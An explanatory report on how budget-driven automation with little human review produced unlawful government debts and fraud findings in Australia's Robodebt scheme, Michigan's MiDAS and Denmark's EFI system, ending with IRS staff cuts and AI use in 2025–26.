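Home Office managers raised caseworkers' targets in the month that a new tool finished reaching their offices. The Australian government went further and put the savings from an automated scheme for recovering welfare debts in its national budget before officials had tested the scheme's decisions. Between 2015 and 2019, officials used the scheme, which became known as Robodebt, to demand money from hundreds of thousands of people who did not owe the amounts demanded. Michigan's unemployment agency had a similar failure from 2013 with a computer system called MiDAS, which issued tens of thousands of fraud findings that nobody had checked.

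### How the forecast became a target

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry under the former judge Catherine Holmes, traced the scheme back to late 2014. barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a legal blog post, reproduces the overview of her report. Officials at the Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid benefits, wanted to find people who had declared too little of their wages while claiming. The social services minister agreed in February 2015 that they could develop the idea, and a cabinet committee approved it on 25 March. In May it became the largest part of a budget package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. (Dollar amounts are Australian until the account turns to Michigan.)

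The forecast started from 866,857 cases in three financial years in which a person's declared earnings did not match the tax office's records. Officials expected to save $1.1 billion by reviewing them all, or about $1,270 a case:

forecast saving = cases reviewed × average saving per case

The estimates of the number of debts and their average size were both doubtful. A mismatch does not prove an overpayment, because employers report pay by the year and claimants declare it by the fortnight. DHS had also been reviewing about 20,000 files a year by hand, choosing those with the largest mismatches and the strongest signs of overpayment. Holmes thought those reviews had probably already found most of the money. DHS later had to accept that it had overestimated both figures.

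The staffing formula helps to explain why the plan left reviewers out. Suppose a manual review takes four hours at $60 an hour, both invented figures. An officer could finish about 360 files in a year of 215 working days with 400 usable minutes each, so DHS would need 56 officers for its usual 20,000 files and about 2,400 to review 866,857 in a single year. The cost would not have been prohibitive if the forecast was right, since each review would come to $240, less than a fifth of the expected saving per file. But reviewers would also have cancelled debts that people did not owe, and the forecast did not allow for that.

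Most of the money was to come from benefits that DHS would claw back, whereas Denmark, the subject of the next section, planned to save on staff. But the Australian forecast still depended on keeping staff out of the process, and the overview calls the move to an online process "critical to achieving the predicted savings".

Once a government puts a saving in its budget, its published finances depend on that money arriving. The department responsible then has a number of cases to complete, and any official who wants to slow down or add a check has to explain the missing money. According to the inquiry, this is roughly what happened at DHS. Senior officials measured success by "the numbers of reviews completed and the amount of savings achieved", according to extracts from the report in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, a selection by an advocacy group.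 Karen Harfield, who managed customer compliance at DHS, told the inquiry that senior staff resisted an overhaul because the budget targets required more interventions (The New Daily, *Top staff resistant to robodebt overhaul*, 2022). Her account of her colleagues' motives is weaker evidence than a document would be, but it is consistent with the report's findings that in 2016 managers told the minister about record numbers of reviews and left out the problems that staff had raised.

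The government also enlarged the target before it had results. Its 2015 mid-year budget update added two more financial years of cases, and the next year's update added another three. DHS did not open the online system until July 2016, and then only to a limited group. It rolled the system out fully in September without properly evaluating the pilots it had run in 2015. The final trial group had about 1,000 people. After the full rollout, DHS sent 20,000 letters a week, as many cases as its officers had previously reviewed in a year.

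### The checks the design removed

Under the old process, a mismatch with tax records was only a reason to open a file. A compliance officer reviewed the file, asked the person whether there was a simple explanation and, if there was none, required the employer to report when and how much it had paid. DHS might then raise a debt.

Under Robodebt, DHS sent the person a letter with an income figure for a period and told them to go online and explain why it differed from the income they had reported. If they did not answer, or could not disprove the figure, the software divided the income evenly across the fortnights in the period. If a fortnight's share was more than the person could earn without losing benefit, the software calculated an overpayment. DHS could then add a 10% penalty, deduct the debt from current benefits, take the person's tax refund or use debt collectors.

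Claimants therefore had to do the investigating that officers used to do, for wages up to five years old. DHS's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months, and some employers had gone out of business. Some former claimants had moved and never got the letter. Others logged on and confirmed the employer's name and the annual total because both were correct. DHS had not warned them that it would use the answer to raise a debt.

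DHS officials left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to reply online, and they told compliance officers to send callers back to the website. By the department's count, 99,404 people had debts that were based on averaged earnings as of 27 January 2017. They were 76% of everyone the online system had dealt with.

### A false debt, step by step

The law based each fortnight's benefit on what the person earned in that fortnight. In a simplified example with invented rates, a benefit pays $500 a fortnight, and a claimant can earn $100 without losing any of it. Above that, she loses 50 cents of benefit for every dollar she earns.

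A woman is out of work for the first 13 fortnights of the financial year. She truthfully declares no earnings and receives a $500 benefit each fortnight. She then finds a job at $1,600 a fortnight and stops claiming. Her employer reports $20,800 to the tax office and gives the whole financial year as the period, as the law allowed. Averaging turns this into $800 a fortnight for all 26 fortnights.

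| Each fortnight | While out of work (13) | While in work (13) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $0 | $1,600 |
| Earnings after averaging | $800 | $800 |
| Benefit she received | $500 | $0 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | $500 | $0 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | $150 | Not claiming |
| Alleged overpayment | $350 | – |

The software would allege a debt of 13 × $350, or $4,550, and the penalty would bring it to $5,005. She owes nothing.

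If she had earned $800 every fortnight and declared none of it, the same calculation would have been correct. The annual total is the same in both cases, so the tax records alone could not show which had happened. An officer could have found out by asking the employer when she started work. Averaging is reliable only for people with steady earnings, and many people on benefits earn irregularly.

### The legal advice

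Officials knew about the legal problem before the cabinet committee met. In November 2014, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that the proposed averaging "did not accord with legislation", the legal magazine LSJ reports. The document sent to ministers in February 2015 said the scheme would need a change in the law.

By 3 March the budget proposal no longer mentioned averaging and now stated that the way officials assessed income would not change. Yet it still included the same 866,857 reviews, and the expected saving had fallen only from about $1.2 billion to $1.1 billion. Holmes concluded that nobody closely involved could have believed that officials had dropped averaging from the plan. Dropping it should have changed the forecast much more.

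She referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission. The commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled DSS colleagues during preparation of the cabinet proposal, and that in 2017 another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments. The commission cleared the other four of corrupt conduct. It did not refer the two officials to prosecutors because there was too little evidence admissible in a criminal court.

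The Ombudsman's 2017 inquiry was an early chance to stop the scheme. Newspapers had been reporting wrong debts since December 2016, and DSS had obtained a new opinion from one of its lawyers that DHS could use averaging "as a last resort". The opinion cited no statute or case. When the Ombudsman asked about earlier advice, DSS officials also handed over the 2014 opinion, but falsely said that DHS had since changed the scheme to address the concerns it raised. The Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the system's rules reflected the law. Ministers then cited his report when people questioned whether Robodebt was legal.

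People could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and some of its members cancelled debts because averaging alone could not prove them. DHS recalculated those people's debts but kept averaging everyone else's earnings. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so few outsiders could see the pattern.

In August 2018 an outside law firm sent DSS a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible, which DSS never had finalised. The government changed course only after two claimants went to the Federal Court in 2019. In September the Solicitor-General, who advises the government on law, said that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without evidence of steady fortnightly earnings. On 19 November the government announced that it would stop raising debts on averaged income alone.

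### Staff who could not check

Robodebt still employed compliance officers, far more than its designers had intended. So many people struggled with the website that DHS had to bring in many short-term and agency workers to handle enquiries, an early example of the rehiring that a later section covers.

Some of these workers described a quota. In YourLifeChoices' *Robo-debt whistleblowers lift the lid on the controversial scheme*, a compliance officer on an outside contract says that managers required three finalised reviews a day and 15 a week. Whistleblowers also said that managers publicly shamed staff for low numbers, and that the pressure led staff to cut corners and make mistakes. The department's general manager, Hank Jongen, denied that staff had to finalise a set number of reviews a week and said that the figures on an office whiteboard were not debt targets.

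If the claim is true, three cases in 400 usable minutes allows about 2 hours and 13 minutes each. This is far more than Cigna's 1.2 seconds, but a quota of finalised cases can still discourage checking. An officer who writes to an employer for payroll dates may wait weeks for a reply before the case counts. If she accepts the averaged figure, she can finalise it the same day.

Alleged restrictions on what officers could check may have been a greater obstacle than lack of time. In January 2017 a worker at Centrelink, the department's benefits service, told a journalist and the minister's office about errors in the system. The worker alleged that officers "are not allowed to check the results of the automated system" against evidence that the person or employer had already supplied. The department publicly dismissed the allegations as incorrect, although officials had recognised that they needed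 to introduce a manual check.

Luke Baker, who reviewed disputed Centrelink decisions from 2014 to 2017, told the inquiry that the files no longer explained how a debt arose. In The QLDR's *‘Bizarre’ debt notices flagged by Centrelink employees*, he says that the basis for the debts "seemed bizarre or magical" and that staff got no training in reviewing them. Like Cigna's doctors, he could not have tested a decision even with a full day for each case.

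### What Robodebt saved and cost

In 2020 the government promised to refund or cancel every debt that was based wholly or partly on averaging. It refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of nearly $2,000 each, and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts.

Claimants had brought a class action on the day the government abandoned averaging, and the government settled it in November 2020, on the morning set for trial. About $112 million went to group members in 2022, according to *New robodebt class action settlement* from Services Australia, DHS's successor. Their lawyers appealed in September 2024, and on 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a second settlement with a further $475 million in compensation. SBS's *Government to pay further $475m to robodebt victims in class action settlement* puts the whole deal at $548.5 million, including up to $60 million for administration and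 up to $13.5 million for legal costs. About 125,000 people had registered, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026), so compensation would average $3,800 each.

Holmes also estimated the scheme's effect on the budget, in a page of her report that the minister reads out in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. Running the scheme and winding it up cost about $971 million. After deducting its savings, the net cost was about $565 million, which implies savings of roughly $406 million, under a quarter of the $1.7 billion in the 2015 budget. The comparison is rough because the 2015 figure covered a wider package and the government later added more years of cases to the scheme. The New Daily puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion, which presumably includes items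 such as refunds or compensation that Holmes counted separately.

None of these figures includes the time people spent finding old payslips, or the worse harm. Some people went without food, and a number of people with alleged debts died by suicide.

### Michigan's ten-day rule

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) went live in October 2013. It replaced a 30-year-old mainframe, and the state wanted better service, more accurate data and lower operating costs, according to Open Minds' *Audit Of Michigan Integrated Data Automated System* (2017), a summary of a state audit.

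Michigan's unemployment rate peaked at 15.3% after the 2008 financial crisis, and by 2010 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion. State auditors found that the agency might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years. Carr writes in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that the state intended MiDAS to improve efficiency, reduce fraud and raise revenue.

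Steve Gray, a law professor who ran a legal project for unemployed workers, describes how the software reached a finding in Michigan Public's *Michigan's unemployment system is an automated mess*:

1. The claimant applied for benefits by choosing from fixed answers, with no real space to explain. MiDAS sent the employer a questionnaire as well.
2. If the two sets of answers differed, MiDAS treated the difference as possible fraud by the claimant, never by the employer.
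3. MiDAS sent the claimant a second questionnaire. If it registered no response within ten days, it found the claimant guilty of fraud.
4. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, the debt went to collection.

Some people learned of the finding only when the state took money from their wages or tax refund. Gray said MiDAS had replaced human adjudicators. He thought this could be good in itself, since computers are consistent and cost less, but he objected to the software's presumption of fraud.

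By his estimate, fraud accounted for only 2% to 3% of the benefits the state paid. When fraud is that rare, a loose test for it is very unreliable. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 claimants cheat, and the system catches all of them but also accuses one in ten honest claimants. It accuses 98 honest people and 20 cheats, so 83% of its fraud findings are wrong. If it missed any of the cheats, that share would be higher.

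MiDAS did worse. Between late 2013 and mid-2015 it produced 53,633 automated fraud findings, and a state review of 22,427 of them found that 93% were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review*. That is about 20,900 false findings. If the others were wrong as often, the total would be near 50,000. Carr's figure of about 40,000 people is compatible with this, because Gray said MiDAS could issue several findings against one person. A wrong fraud finding does not always mean the person owed nothing, since claimants can also be overpaid through an honest mistake.

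In August 2015 the agency stopped letting MiDAS issue fraud findings. It said that trained staff would investigate and decide every case, and would contact the claimant or employer when they needed more information. The legislature later approved a bill that, according to the agency, wrote the new practice into law. Bridge Michigan reports that the state agreed to further reforms in 2017 and settled a class action for $20 million in the autumn of 2022. A court approved the settlement for about 3,000 people in January 2024, more than eight years after the agency stopped the automated findings. The settlement amounts to an average of about $6,700 each before any legal costs.

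Gray later became the agency's director. During the pandemic, while he was in charge, the agency removed MiDAS's fraud controls to process a surge in claims more quickly. State auditors afterwards called for "improved human intervention". The agency took the fastest way through its caseload both in 2013, when it accused people who had not replied, and in 2020, when it paid claims without checking for fraud.

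### The rule, the missing review and the money

Each system combined a bad rule with little or no review, at an agency that needed money. The effects of these three factors are hard to separate, but a few comparisons help.

Manual handling did not correct the bad rule in Australia's 2015 pilot, because employees were instructed to do what the software would later do. When someone did not respond, staff raised a debt from the tax data. Only about 40% of people made contact. Holmes concluded that if the full scheme went the same way, 60% of its interventions would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate.

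| Arrangement | What counted as proof | Who decided | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| DHS before Robodebt | Details from the claimant or employer | Compliance officers | About 20,000 files a year |
| Robodebt pilot, 2015 | Averaged tax data, if the person did not respond | Staff | About 60% of interventions likely to give inaccurate debts |
| Robodebt online, to January 2017 | Averaged tax data, unless the person disproved it | Software in most cases | 76% of people had debts from averaging |
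| MiDAS, 2013 to 2015 | Mismatched answers and ten days' silence | Software | 93% of the reviewed fraud findings wrong |

The first row is evidence that review mattered. For years before Robodebt, DHS used the same kind of tax data and sometimes averaged it, often after the claimant had agreed that the average matched their actual earnings. Officers and claimants could catch a false match before it became a debt. The overview does not give an error rate for those years, so the old process may also have produced wrong debts, but it handled 20,000 files a year and used evidence from employers.

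In Michigan, Gray said that when his clients' cases reached a judge, the agency often conceded that there was no evidence of fraud. If so, the mistakes were obvious once someone looked. Gray is a lawyer describing only the cases he saw, but the state's own review is consistent with his account. Neither source shows how well staff would have done under the original rules with a full caseload. Staff who had to treat ten days without a reply as fraud would presumably have made many of the same false findings. The August 2015 change does not settle this either, because it both brought back human decisions and allowed staff to ask for more evidence.

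The budget forecast best explains why Australian officials used the bad rule without review, and why they continued to do so after the complaints began. If reviewers had asked employers for payroll dates, each case would have cost more and there would have been fewer debts, so DHS could not have met the forecast with proper checking. Averaging also let DHS record a debt when a person did not reply, and these debts counted towards the savings.

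The government had motives besides money. The social services minister had promised in January 2015 to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat", and in 2017 ministers defended the scheme as recovering taxpayers' money from people who did not deserve it. Some officials also hid what they knew about the law. A government under less budget pressure might still have approved the scheme, but it would have had less reason to expand it before seeing the results.

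The evidence of a financial motive is weaker for Michigan. The state's unemployment penalty fund grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million, and the legislature used $10 million of it to help balance the state budget. The state therefore had a financial interest in fraud findings once they began to bring in penalties, but this does not prove that anyone designed MiDAS to raise money. Gray suspected the agency of multiplying its findings to obtain federal money but offered no proof.

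The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made 57 recommendations, several of which concern budget forecasts. It recommended that officials who propose a saving from welfare compliance document their assumptions and data sources and give them to the finance department to test. Budget proposals should also state whether they need a change in the law and include any legal advice. For automated decisions, the commission recommended a clear route for people to seek a review, public access to the rules that the software applies, and a body to audit the systems. It did not recommend how many staff an agency should have to check automated debts before sending them out, or how long those staff should have for each one.

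## Denmark's debt collection system: staff savings planned around software that did not work

Denmark's government, unlike Australia's, built the job cuts it expected into its budget. In 2005 it decided that the tax agency, SKAT, would collect almost every overdue debt to the public sector, with far fewer staff. A new computer system called EFI (Et Fælles Inddrivelsessystem, "a common collection system") was meant to do much of the work. SKAT started using the first part of EFI in September 2013, more than six years after the first date the government had given parliament. Two years later the government closed the system because it had led to unlawful collections.

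### The plan to merge, automate and shrink

Until November 2005, municipalities, the police, a state finance agency and the customs and tax authority each collected unpaid debts. A merger then moved this work to SKAT, the national tax authority. According to Rigsrevisionen's *Beretning til Statsrevisorerne om SKATs fusion af inddrivelsesområdet* (2010), a report by Denmark's national auditor, the government expected the merger to apply the same rules to all debtors, reduce duplicated work and save on staff. Caseworkers had to log on to several systems to deal with one debt. EFI, the planned collection software, was meant to combine everything a person owed in a single account and process more cases automatically.

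The 2005 bill was based on EFI being ready in the first half of 2007. In May 2006 the ministry moved the date to early 2009, in 2008 to December 2010, and in 2009 to the end of 2011. The staff savings were not postponed to match. The plan behind the 2007 budget measured them in staff-years, each equal to one full-time employee's work for a year.

| Period | Cuts planned | Cuts made, or expected as of November 2009 |
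|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 97 | 97 |
| 2006 | 330 | 330 |
| 2007 | 45 | 45 |
| 2008 | 63 | 63 |
| 2009 | 283 | 119 |
| 2010–2012 | 32 | 266 (expected) |
| Total | 850 | 920 |

By the end of 2009, SKAT had cut 654 staff-years from debt collection, and EFI did not yet exist. Cutting some posts early was defensible, because some of the planned savings were to come from larger offices and shared working methods, which needed no new software. The state compensated SKAT for the 134 staff-years of savings that EFI's delay postponed, which spared Danish managers some of the pressure that the budget forecast put on Australian officials. The compensation covered only the savings that officials had tied to EFI.

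A political agreement ruled out dismissals, so SKAT had to make the savings through resignations and retirements and could not choose who left. A deal with staff also limited compulsory transfers. Fewer municipal employees than expected had moved to SKAT. Managers filled gaps by moving people from other tasks and lending provincial bailiffs to the Copenhagen area. In May 2007 a group of senior managers concluded that they could not reasonably press staff any further.

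SKAT also did not know which skills it had lost. It recorded employees' skills in 2006, but the results could not show whether employees had the right skills for their tasks, and it did not start a new survey until 2009. Statsrevisorerne's *Beretning om SKAT's fusion af inddrivelsesområdet*, which includes comments from the politicians who scrutinise Denmark's public accounts, criticised SKAT for not doing enough to secure staff with the right skills.

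### Did 300 bailiffs leave?

Rigsrevisionen's *Report on SKAT's (the Danish customs and tax administration) system modernization project* (2015) gives EFI's planned saving as 315 staff-years, which SKAT expected to achieve in 2016 at the earliest. EFI was one of six computer projects that were supposed to save 905 staff-years in total and had saved 190 by the time of the report. (The 920 in the table differs because it covers only collection work and includes savings from the merger.) By contrast, according to an account from Copenhagen Business School, the state did achieve its saving on 300 bailiffs, while collection stopped.

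The tax ministry's answer to a parliamentary question, *SAU Alm.del endeligt svar på spørgsmål 315* (Lauritzen and Dirks, 2017), gives the collection staff as 1,111 staff-years in 2011, 1,039 in 2013 and 886 in 2015. Staffing fell by 225 staff-years, or a fifth, and two-thirds of the fall came after 2013, while the remaining staff were making up for functions that the EFI software lacked. The ministry warns that the years are not fully comparable because SKAT reorganised collection several times.

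SKAT therefore lost many of the people EFI was meant to replace, although EFI had not taken over their work. Rigsrevisionen's figure is so low apparently because it counts only savings that SKAT could credit to its new systems. The official figures do not show how many of those who left were bailiffs. Bailiffs worked in only one of SKAT's five collection units, so the "300" may be a loose version of the 315 planned posts. Collection shrank drastically but did not stop.

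In a follow-up to its 2010 report, Rigsrevisionen found that SKAT had received extra resources and had not carried out the planned savings, while arrears kept rising. The tax minister accepted this in a speech published by Skatteministeriet, the tax ministry, and attributed the missing savings to EFI's delay. SKAT had thus made large cuts before the software existed, was partly spared further cuts while it was late, and lost more staff once it was running badly. Canada's government also cut staff around new software, the Phoenix pay system, which a later section covers.

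### A system for simple cases

The ministry had the consultancy Accenture examine EFI between February and September 2015. Accenture's *Overlay Report* (2015) describes EFI as an attempt to fully automate collection with minimal manual work, and as far more complex than comparable systems abroad. SKAT collected 490 types of public debt, and different laws determined how each type earned interest and how SKAT could collect it, so the software had to apply many complicated rules.

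EFI had about 1,000 errors after its launch, and two years of corrections did not reduce the number significantly. Its designers had concentrated on what Accenture calls "the simple path", the most common route through the system when all the information is correct, so EFI could process only very simple cases. The rest waited or went to staff. SKAT switched off most of the automation after the launch, and Accenture thought that using it as designed would have sent debtors too many letters and notices.

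SKAT and its suppliers had run only 54% of the tests they had planned, and 52% of the planned tests passed. Almost all the tests they ran were therefore successful, which might have reassured a manager who saw only the pass rate. Accenture concluded that SKAT had put a "substantially untested" system into use.

The way EFI handled time limits helps explain the unlawful collections. Danish debts expire after a certain period unless the authorities take steps to prevent it, and the state may not enforce an expired debt. EFI's accounting module stored expiry dates in at least two places, and the dates did not always match. The system could not handle debts that had expired but had not been written off, so it continued to apply collection measures to them. It also accepted any date in the right format, and the authorities that sent in debts could later change the date or amount without a check.

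Accenture examined samples of the system, and SKAT had limited opportunity to check Accenture's final reports. Accenture's advice to close EFI and build a replacement also favoured the kind of work that consultancies sell. But its findings fit with the national auditor's earlier findings, and the government reached the same conclusion that September. Rigsrevisionen (2016) notes that the ministry then had to rework planned improvements to collection because they had depended on EFI.

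### Staff who repaired data instead of collecting debts

Rigsrevisionen's *Report on SKAT's management of arrears* (2014) found that SKAT knew before the launch that some functions would be missing and that old debts with wrong time limits would move into EFI. SKAT drew up a list of errors to correct first, but did not plan how much manual work the missing functions would require, or for how long. It therefore had no estimate of two figures in the staffing formula, the number of cases left for people and the minutes each would take.

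SKAT added resources and moved people from other departments to do the manual work. In September 2014 it decided to use 80% of its collection resources to solve these problems until the end of the year, leaving 20% to collect debts. Rigsrevisionen counted 1,200 staff-years in collection, so 80% was equivalent to about 960 full-time staff. On the ministry's narrower count of 938 staff-years for 2014, it was about 750. The work covered corrections of all kinds, so these figures do not measure how many people entered debts by hand.

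Four months at the higher rate comes to 320 staff-years of work. EFI was supposed to save 315 in a whole year.

### The judgement EFI left out

Some of the work was well suited to automation. For debts owed by private individuals, caseworkers applied set rules to work out what a debtor could afford and whether to agree instalments or deduct money from wages.

Collecting from businesses took more judgement, because after a computer had sorted them a caseworker assessed whether each one was able and willing to pay. SKAT's guidance divided them into those that wanted to pay but needed time, those that lacked the will or the means, and those that had decided not to pay. The caseworker could agree instalments, respond to a broken agreement, withdraw the firm's licence to trade or ask for its bankruptcy. Asking for bankruptcy too early could destroy a business that would have paid, but the debt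 grew if the caseworker waited too long. SKAT told the auditors that it could not usefully record a firm's category because firms constantly moved between categories. Staff therefore had to reassess a firm each time they opened its case.

Accenture listed functions that EFI lacked, including managing cases and workloads, seizing assets, handling insolvent debtors and marking particular debtors for attention. Most of these tasks required judgement, and EFI could not have replaced the people doing them even if everything its designers built had worked.

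The old way of working had problems too, however. In 2008, tax centres west of the Great Belt, the strait that divides Denmark, tended to prioritise business debts above DKK 50,000 (about €7,000), while those to the east prioritised debts above DKK 200,000. Internal auditors found caseworkers agreeing new instalments with debtors who had broken earlier agreements. Staff also wrongly marked some debts as uncollectible. When the tax centres handed cases to a national collection centre without preparing them properly, SKAT had to write off DKK 781.5 million, partly because debts had expired.

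The effect of losing staff is therefore hard to measure. Someone who knows a type of debt can notice that an expiry date makes no sense, while EFI checked only that there was a date. The available activity figures suggest weaker collection. SKAT used wage deductions less after the merger, and their use was still below the 2005 level in 2009, despite a 23% rise that year. Total arrears rose by 34% between the end of 2006 and the end of 2009, to DKK 66.9 billion. SKAT blamed the recession and stronger legal protection for debtors, but it could not say how much the legal protection had contributed. Arrears had also been rising before the recession, when more people could afford to pay. Better staffing might not have prevented this, since the merger itself disrupted the work.

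### Who was to blame

According to the 2010 audit, the first timetable was too optimistic. Delays to other systems that it needed held EFI up further, and in December 2008 SKAT cancelled a contract with the supplier of one of them. The 2015 audit put the cost of the whole modernisation at about DKK 1.5 billion, nearly three times the planned amount. It criticised SKAT for taking large risks without basic project management tools, but noted that the suppliers' performance had also affected the outcome.

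Accenture traced many of the faults to design decisions. SKAT had managed two suppliers, one for EFI and one for its accounting module, although neither program was useful without the other. Nobody had written an overall design or a complete list of what the combined system had to do. The suppliers also made the final decision on which corrections went into each weekly update. Accenture did not examine whether the suppliers had met their contracts.

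The ministry sued KMD, the company that supplied EFI, for DKK 692 million. DKNYT's news report *KMD betaler 200 mio. kr. for det problemramte EFI-system* says that they settled for DKK 200 million including VAT, partly in cash and partly in discounts on other contracts. The tax minister, Karsten Lauritzen, said that KMD was accepting its share of responsibility for the failure, but this was the customer's account of KMD's position. The amount does not show how much KMD was at fault, since both sides may have settled to avoid the cost and risk of a trial.

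### Rebuilding by hand

SKAT had to recruit soon after EFI closed. In June 2016 the tax employees' union reported a target of adding 315 people to collection (DTS, 2016), the same as the number of staff-years EFI had been meant to save. By 12 May, 192 had joined. Collection staff rose from 886 staff-years in 2015 to 1,050 in early 2017, slightly above the 2013 level. The recruits needed training, and there was now far more to put right.

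The replacement was PSRM, an American product for tax authorities. Rigsrevisionen's *The development of a new tax recovery system (PSRM)* (2019) reports a budget of DKK 1.1 billion and a plan to finish development by the end of 2018. At the start of 2019, PSRM still could not support the seizure of assets or deduct money from every type of income, and staff had to correct the consequences of its errors by hand. About 800 public bodies were supposed to use it to collect the debts owed to them, but by August 2019 only 47 had full or partial access. Some of the delay came from a sensible precaution the ministry took after EFI, which was to require every debt to meet specific legal requirements before entering the new system. Many of the records were poor. Arrears had reached about DKK 118 billion by the end of 2018.

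Gældsstyrelsen, the Danish Debt Collection Agency, which had taken over debt collection from SKAT, set a target for 2020 of assessing at least 400,000 old debts by hand to see whether they were still legally enforceable. It completed about 322,000 assessments in the first three quarters and reported 671,756 for the year, which implies that it counted more in the last quarter than in the first three combined. The agency had started to include newer debts in the count, which probably explains much of the increase.

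EFI and its accounting module had held more than 30 million debts. Checking them all by hand at 400,000 a year would take more than 75 years, so most would need automatic checks or a decision to give up collecting them. Counting completed assessments also gives staff a reason to start with the easy ones. The agency's targets do not show how long staff spent on each debt or how often they found one unenforceable.

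In a later answer to parliament, Skatteministeriet said that restoring collection had proved more complex than expected because large parts of the debt contained data errors unrelated to expiry. *Gældsstyrelsens vejledning om muligheder for at afhjælpe udfordringer forbundet med uafklaret gæld* (2025), an inquiry by Folketingets Ombudsmand, the parliamentary ombudsman, concerns debts that the agency could not collect and people could not pay off because of data errors or doubts about the debts' legality.

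One political agreement set a time limit for some of these cases. Skatteministeriet's fact sheet *Politiske initiativer i aftale* says that the agency would move more staff to debts with payments locked in the system, and would write off such a debt if it could not establish within 12 months that collecting it was lawful. A missed deadline therefore benefits the debtor, whereas under Robodebt a claimant's silence produced a debt. The state loses money if it has too few reviewers, which gives it a reason to hire enough of them.

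### Collection in 2026

Arrears totalled about DKK 152 billion at the end of 2022, the latest official figure, according to Gældsstyrelsen's *Danskernes gæld 2023* (2023). That is more than twice the 2009 figure, though definitions may have changed. The number of debtors has since fallen by nearly 24%, to 986,000 at the end of 2024 (count from Gældsstyrelsen's *Antal skyldnere i 2024*). New rules for cancelling small debts and forgiving others probably contributed.

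Automation now works better in at least one area. Gældsstyrelsen's *Inddrivelsesprovenu i 2024* reports collections of DKK 15.3 billion that year, up from about 11 billion in 2019 after adjusting for economic growth. It credits this partly to new rules that let the agency deduct money from wages automatically. In 2023, however, the agency still could not make wage deductions for some debts because its systems did not support them, and other debts were locked over doubts about their legality or data, according to its *Årsrapport 2023* (2024).

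Gældsstyrelsen's main target makes progress harder to judge because it combines money collected with debts written off. For 2025, the agency aimed to remove DKK 29.1 billion of debt. If it collected as much as in 2024, nearly half of that would be write-offs. Writing off a debt that nobody can lawfully collect is reasonable, but a manager could also meet this target by writing off debts that a caseworker might have recovered.

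Decisions on debt relief requests still depend on each person's circumstances. Folketingets Ombudsmand (2026) reports that the agency closed 3,442 of these cases in 2025, taking 177 days on average, 65 fewer than the year before. The backlog fell from 1,474 cases to 660.

By late 2025 the agency had about 1,530 employees, according to Eurofound (2025), the EU body that tracks job losses. That is far more than the 886 staff-years of 2015, though the two counts may not cover the same work. On 24 November 2025 the agency announced that it would dismiss 100 to 110 employees as part of a government plan to cut administrative costs.

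The agency collects about DKK 10 million a year per employee. If a post costs DKK 600,000 a year (an invented figure), cutting it loses the state money when the employee was bringing in more than that, which is 6% of the average. Some posts surely bring in less, particularly where wage deductions are now automatic. Identifying them requires figures on how much each kind of work recovers, which SKAT did not have when it made its first cuts.

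## US federal agencies in 2025 and 2026: staff cuts first, AI afterwards

Like Denmark's tax agency, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) lost staff before it had software that could do their work, but much faster. It had about 102,000 employees at the start of 2025 and about 74,000 at the end, according to ABC News' *IRS did better than expected in tax season after slashing staff*. Most of the cuts came from a drive to shrink the federal workforce, led by Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency, and officials turned to AI to manage with fewer people.

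### The Treasury's case for a smaller IRS

In May 2025 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended the cuts before a House subcommittee, according to the transcript in the House Committee on Appropriations' *Financial Services and General Government Appropriations for 2026* (2026). Steny Hoyer, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, asked whether Bessent was confident that new technology would arrive within three or four years and justify having fewer staff. Bessent said he expected substantial progress and that the IRS could improve tax collection "through smarter IT, through this AI boom". In his answer, he did not name a system or say how many people it would replace.

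Bessent mainly argued that the IRS was only returning to its size before the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which had paid for a large expansion. *IRS workforce issues prominent among watchdog's FY27 priorities* (Heckman, 2026) reports that the Treasury's inspector general for tax later found the headcount "consistent with historical staffing" levels, but also found that the cuts had been rapid and that many experienced employees had left. Bessent told the subcommittee that hiring inexperienced collection agents does not raise more money, because the most demanding collection work takes time to learn. If he is right, new recruits will not soon make up for the people who left.

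He also said the IRS was 30 years behind on an IT modernisation project that might have wasted up to $50 billion. He said the Treasury had already cut $2 billion from the agency's IT budget without disrupting operations, partly by ending wasteful contracts and unused licences.

Bessent came closest to claiming a saving when he discussed paper processing. The IRS had spent about $450 million on it the previous year, with nearly 6,500 full-time staff. The Treasury aimed to cut that spending to under $20 million by the end of President Trump's term through automation and policy changes. At the same cost per person, $20 million would pay for about 290 people.

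The IRS's contract for scanning and storing paper ended in May 2025, and officials could not say how many staff they would need to process returns in the 2026 filing season. In January 2026, after signing a longer contract, the agency still had no staffing targets. FedScoop's *IRS cuts leave filing season operations, modernization work 'in flux'* reports these details from an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which concluded that the IRS's staff reductions "were not targeted or strategic".

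### Losing the people who build the tools

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a separate audit, lists 126 uses of AI at the IRS in June 2025, up from 10 in 2022. Only 49 were in operation (The Washington Times, 2026), and the rest were still in development. Many of the uses for detecting fraud and unpaid tax give a return a risk score or recommend an audit, and an employee then reviews the result and decides whether to go ahead. The IRS therefore needs auditors to act on the results and specialists to build, maintain and check the software, but it lost many of both in 2025.

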